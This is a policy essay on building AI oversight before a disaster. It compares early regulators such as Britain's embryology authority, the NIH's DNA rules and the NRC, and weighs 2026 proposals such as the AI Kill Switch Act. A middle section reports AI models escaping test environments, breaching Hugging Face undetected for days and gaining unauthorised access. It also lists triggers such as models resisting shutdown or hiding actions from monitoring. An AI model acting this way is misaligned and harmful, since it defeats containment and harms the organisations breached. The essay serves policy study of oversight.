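Governments can build much of an AI oversight system before a disaster, but they will probably get some of its technical standards wrong. They can give an agency staff, access to models and the power to stop a model before anyone knows how one will fail. Choosing the right tests is harder because nobody has seen the failures those tests should detect. The record of regulators founded early suggests that such an agency can work if it controls something companies need and can revise its rules as it learns.

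### What a disaster gives reformers

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a public problem. Thomas Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Some groups then try to spread public concern, while others try to contain it. The effect on legislation depends on the type of event. In 1989 the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and public anger ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had less effect on legislation because its harm was hard to see and people already disagreed about nuclear power.

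A disaster can also overcome an industry's resistance to reform, as the Deepwater Horizon blowout did with compulsory safety management. Investigators then find out what went wrong. Before the Lion Air crash, few legislators would have thought to require manufacturers to disclose software that moves an airliner's stabiliser. Legislators who worry about AI have a long list of possible failures and little evidence about which ones will matter.

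Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the general problem the "dilemma of control". Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time a technology's social effects are clear, too many people depend on it to change it easily. But according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, and he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence.

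### Why reforms after a disaster often disappoint

Disasters do not always lead to good reforms, or to any reform. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares ten cases from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, and describes responses that range from cosmetic changes that disguise inaction to reorganised agencies and tighter standards. Its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, suggests that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. Reform can also happen without a crisis, as it did when Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990.

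In a later essay, *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland sorted official responses into five patterns. Only one involves officials investigating thoroughly and then changing policy because of what they found. His example is the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely. More often officials act before they have learned anything, as Congress did with the Patriot Act after September 11, or publish a report mainly for show. Interested parties also use the disaster to push measures they already wanted.

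Haste can damage even a reform that officials had planned. Britain had prepared changes to its insolvency law before the pandemic and passed them during it. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* concludes that the final Act departed from the plan in undesirable ways and that nobody had time to fit it properly to existing law. Officials knew roughly what protection they wanted, but they also needed to have worked out how to deliver it.

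Reforms written after an accident tend to address the causes of that accident. The 2020 aviation law dealt carefully with automatic flight systems, but Boeing's next notorious failure came from four missing bolts. Reforms also weaken over time, as the 2026 merger of the offshore bureaus showed.

The case for waiting is therefore weaker than it first appears, though it may still take a disaster to get a law passed. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists usable policy ideas among the conditions for change after a disaster. The Interior Department could act quickly in 2010 because the oil industry had already written the practice that became the department's safety management rule. A finished draft of an AI law would be valuable even if Congress refused to pass it this year, so it matters who writes it.

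### Three early regulators and one that Congress postponed

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson separates what authorities know about a risk from their means of controlling it, a distinction that is useful for comparing early regulators. He argues that strong control can make up for weak knowledge.

Parliament gave Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority strong powers from the start, without a disaster prompting it to act. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, and Parliament created the authority in 1990. Clinics and laboratories need its licence to create human embryos outside the body, and the law forbids researchers to keep an embryo alive beyond 14 days. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor or an embryo researcher. Licence fees pay for most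 of the authority's work. In 2010 a new government planned to abolish it and share out its duties, but dropped the plan after a consultation.

This is probably the best example of good early design. The authority can refuse permission before treatment or research begins, and Parliament has widened what it may license as the science has changed. But the 14-day limit was easy to enforce for 25 years because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. Two teams first came close in 2016. The authority also oversees a modest number of clinics and laboratories, and many of its hardest questions are about ethics rather than catastrophic accidents.

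Biologists themselves started the regulation of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause on some experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and banned some altogether. The NIH loosened them over the following years as the work continued without harm.

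Parson attributes the success of these rules partly to public funding, which gave the government leverage over researchers, and partly to a small scientific community whose members knew one another. He also admits that the experts may have been lucky, because too little was known to estimate the risk reliably. Governments largely lack the leverage of funding over frontier AI. Companies train the most capable models with private money, so a government cannot set conditions by threatening to withhold a grant.

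The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that separating regulation from promotion does not guarantee good oversight. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the new regulator opened in January 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, with no duty to promote the industry. Yet in October 1979 the presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the regulator had kept some of its predecessor's promotional attitude. It also found that the regulator had concentrated on equipment, paid too little attention to the people operating it, and failed to make good use of an earlier incident at another plant, where operators had faced a similar fault.

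Separating regulation from promotion before the accident did not help the Nuclear Regulatory Commission know what to look for. But it already had engineers and legal authority, so it could act on Kemeny's findings without waiting for Congress to create a new body. It tightened operator training and extended its resident inspector programme. Parson regards American nuclear safety as a success and cites research that projects no deaths from the radiation released at Three Mile Island, though he concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to tell.

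Congress chose to delay rules on passenger safety in commercial spaceflight. The FAA licenses private launches to protect people on the ground, but in 2004 Congress barred the agency for eight years from writing rules to protect passengers, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. Companies must instead tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. Supporters of the ban feared that early rules would freeze designs before anyone knew which were safe.

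That argument was reasonable in 2004, when almost nobody had flown this way, but Congress has kept extending the ban. It did so in 2015, the year after Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. The FAA's 2024 reauthorisation law extended the ban again, to January 2028, so a delay meant to last eight years is now set to last more than 20. A delay like this is also easier to defend for passengers who have signed a consent form than for people whose hospital or power supply might be hit by an AI model's cyberattack.

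The four cases suggest that a government does not have to wait for a disaster before regulating a technology. Britain could refuse a licence in 1991 and American officials could refuse a grant in 1976, although neither knew exactly what might go wrong. But four cases are too few to show how often early regulation works, and none of these technologies closely resembles AI.

### Are the incidents of 2026 warnings?

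In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had chosen to run the test without the usual safeguards and that the breach went undetected for days. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had left testing environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

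Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that some critics thought OpenAI had made careless engineering sound like a machine's escape, while others suspected a publicity stunt. Even if carelessness was the cause, a company that cannot contain its models because of ordinary mistakes needs oversight at least as much as one whose models are unusually good at evading containment.

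That same week, two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government slow or shut down dangerous models. By September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited people familiar with the talks who said that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had largely prompted the bill, so the breach was not the only event that got Congress's attention. The senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026)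 reported that the talks had stalled.

The leading companies responded by signing the White House accord, and two of them promised to admit outside evaluators. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. In November, 26 members of the House formed a caucus on AI safety and cited the breach as a reason. Seven were Republicans, which Smalley (2026) considered notable in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* because the White House opposed regulating AI.

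By mid-October Congress had passed no AI law. That proves little so far, because legislators were slow after much worse events. The American aviation law came 21 months after the second MAX crash, and Japan's Diet took 15 months to replace its nuclear regulator. But both countries could take some steps sooner. The FAA could ground the MAX under its existing powers, as the Interior Department could tighten drilling rules in 2010. No American agency has a comparable statute for frontier AI, so the response to a near miss would depend mainly on a divided Congress and the companies involved. This is perhaps the best reason to create a regulator early, even if it has few rules at first.

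The federal government has found other ways to stop a model. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration had already banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a decision is about safety or a dispute with the company, and other developers cannot know what would lead to the same treatment.

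The breach also shows only part of what new rules should cover. It exposed poor containment during a test of hacking ability, and a law limited to such tests would do nothing about a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

### Trust earned in stages

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma, which are to keep regulation flexible and to better predict a technology's possible futures. Flexibility looks more promising for AI because forecasters disagree widely. Parson likewise argues that rules made under deep uncertainty must let officials tighten, loosen or redirect them. He accepts that this would move some power from elected legislators to technical experts, which is a real drawback.

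One flexible arrangement would make developers show that their tests are reliable before regulators rely on them. At first, government staff would run the important tests themselves. If a developer's results kept matching theirs, the developer could take over the routine tests, while officials kept repeating a random sample of them. Officials should publish the criteria for withdrawing and restoring this authority before any company asks for it, which the FAA failed to do with Boeing.

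Under one hypothetical criterion, officials would repeat 100 randomly chosen tests and withdraw a developer's authority if six or more of its results were seriously wrong. A careful developer with a true error rate of 2 per cent would have a less than 2 per cent chance of losing its authority, while a careless one with a rate of 10 per cent would have about a 94 per cent chance.

To regain the authority, a developer might have to make no more than three errors in a fresh sample of 100. The careful developer would pass about 86 per cent of the time, and the careless one less than 1 per cent. These figures assume that officials choose the sample and that one error does not make another more likely. People can argue about the thresholds, but it is better to do so before anyone knows which company will benefit.

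### Powers that start with a defined event

A legislature can also decide in advance which events will let officials intervene. Two American proposals from 2026 do this very differently. The table draws on Thubron, CNA and the law firm Baker Botts.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues an unintended goal outside controlled testing, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
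| Who can stop the model | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| If the company objects | It can appeal within 48 hours, but the order stays in force | It can argue its case in court |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days for a developer to report an incident | 72 hours for outside evaluators to report an imminent risk |

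The Hugging Face breach would probably have triggered the first bill, because the models pursued an unintended goal outside the test environment. Under the second, the government would have needed to convince a judge that much greater harm was imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed caused damage on that scale. Because the second bill concerns future risk, the lack of past damage would not settle a case, but it suggests that the risk would be hard to prove.

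Officials can act on a model's behaviour before anyone is hurt, so behaviour is a better early trigger than a count of deaths. But behaviour is easier to misread, and a strange result in a badly run test could lead officials to shut down a useful product. A sensible law might therefore set several levels of response. Evidence that a model had hidden its actions could trigger an immediate inspection and an order to preserve records, while a longer suspension would require stronger evidence and a prompt hearing. The Kill Switch Act already includes orders to preserve a model's weights, and it would let the department carry out forensic reviews.

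The main objection to the higher thresholds in Anthropic's draft is that they nearly require a disaster before the government can act. Their defenders can reply that the power to halt a widely used product is itself dangerous, especially in the hands of an administration with political enemies. A judge is a good safeguard against that danger. But the draft restricts the government more than necessary by barring every other federal agency from suspending a model, however quickly a threat develops.

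### Reporting, investigation and review

Any trigger based on an incident depends on somebody reporting the incident. Compulsory reporting should cover near misses as well as disasters. Companies can reasonably have 15 days to give a full account, but the first notice should come much sooner, because a breach can spread to other companies within hours.

Reporting also gives developers an incentive to monitor their models badly, because they will then have fewer incidents to report. The regulator should therefore punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself and check a random sample of developers' logs.

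Somebody independent must then find out what happened. Balleisen and colleagues propose standing expert bodies that investigate the causes of a crisis and recommend policy. The National Transportation Safety Board already does much of this for transport. A similar board for AI could have investigated the July breach without an invitation from OpenAI. Congress could create one without deciding how safe a model must be, so it is a good first step for legislators who agree on little else.

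The spaceflight ban shows that the date of a scheduled review matters less than what happens when it arrives. Opponents can end a safety power just by delaying if it expires unless Congress renews it, but a bad rule can survive for years if it continues until Congress votes to change it. A reasonable compromise would keep reporting duties and inspection powers permanent, let emergency orders lapse after a short period, and make the agency publish a decision on each technical standard every two years. An outdated test would then end unless officials could justify keeping it.

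Flexible rules also need political support. European telecommunications law began with a framework designed to adapt to new technology. *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time* found that the law moved away from that approach as legislators' commitment faded and they pursued new objectives. An AI agency could lose its flexibility in the same way, even if legislators never repealed its rules outright.

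### Incumbents and the wrong standard

Some critics think early rules would protect the leading companies, which can afford tests, lawyers and audits more easily than new companies can. The leading companies can also supply the experts who advise on the rules. Anthropic has given these critics some grounds for suspicion by circulating its own bill, which would override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

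*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an industry-wide early-warning system, acknowledges that incumbents could capture the body in charge. Its remedies include cooling-off periods for staff, panels representing several interests, and in-house technical experts. Thresholds also help by sparing small start-ups. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and only to models that took more than $100 million of computing power, though a company just below the line may have a reason to stay there. The greater risk is that officials will treat the leading companies' current methods as the only acceptable ones, which would burden a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar design.

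The danger of locking in the wrong standard is harder to avoid. Parson lists AI among "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many activities with different risks. A broad rule can burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. He recalls that researchers easily avoided clumsy legal bans on cloning. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) similarly cites early attempts to regulate cyberspace as examples of over-extension. A law that required a particular test of a model's hacking ability could be obsolete within a year.

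This is a strong argument against putting detailed tests in a statute, but a much weaker one against giving an agency the right to inspect models, collect incident reports and act on defined evidence of danger, since none of these depends on a particular test. Defenders of early action must also accept that some of the agency's first standards will be wrong. The NIH's first guidelines were stricter than later evidence justified, and scientists lost time and money as a result, but the NIH was able to relax them. Legislators should be more cautious about rules that are hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban on a line of research.

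Some opponents would rather leave the matter to the courts, which can apply existing law to new harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that courts often do this when other governance is unclear, as in the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released an early internet worm in 1988. The Hawley–Murphy bill would give prosecutors and victims clearer grounds for action. Liability is a useful incentive for companies that expect to survive the claim, but it works less well against a harm large enough to bankrupt the developer, because no court could then make the company pay for most of the damage.
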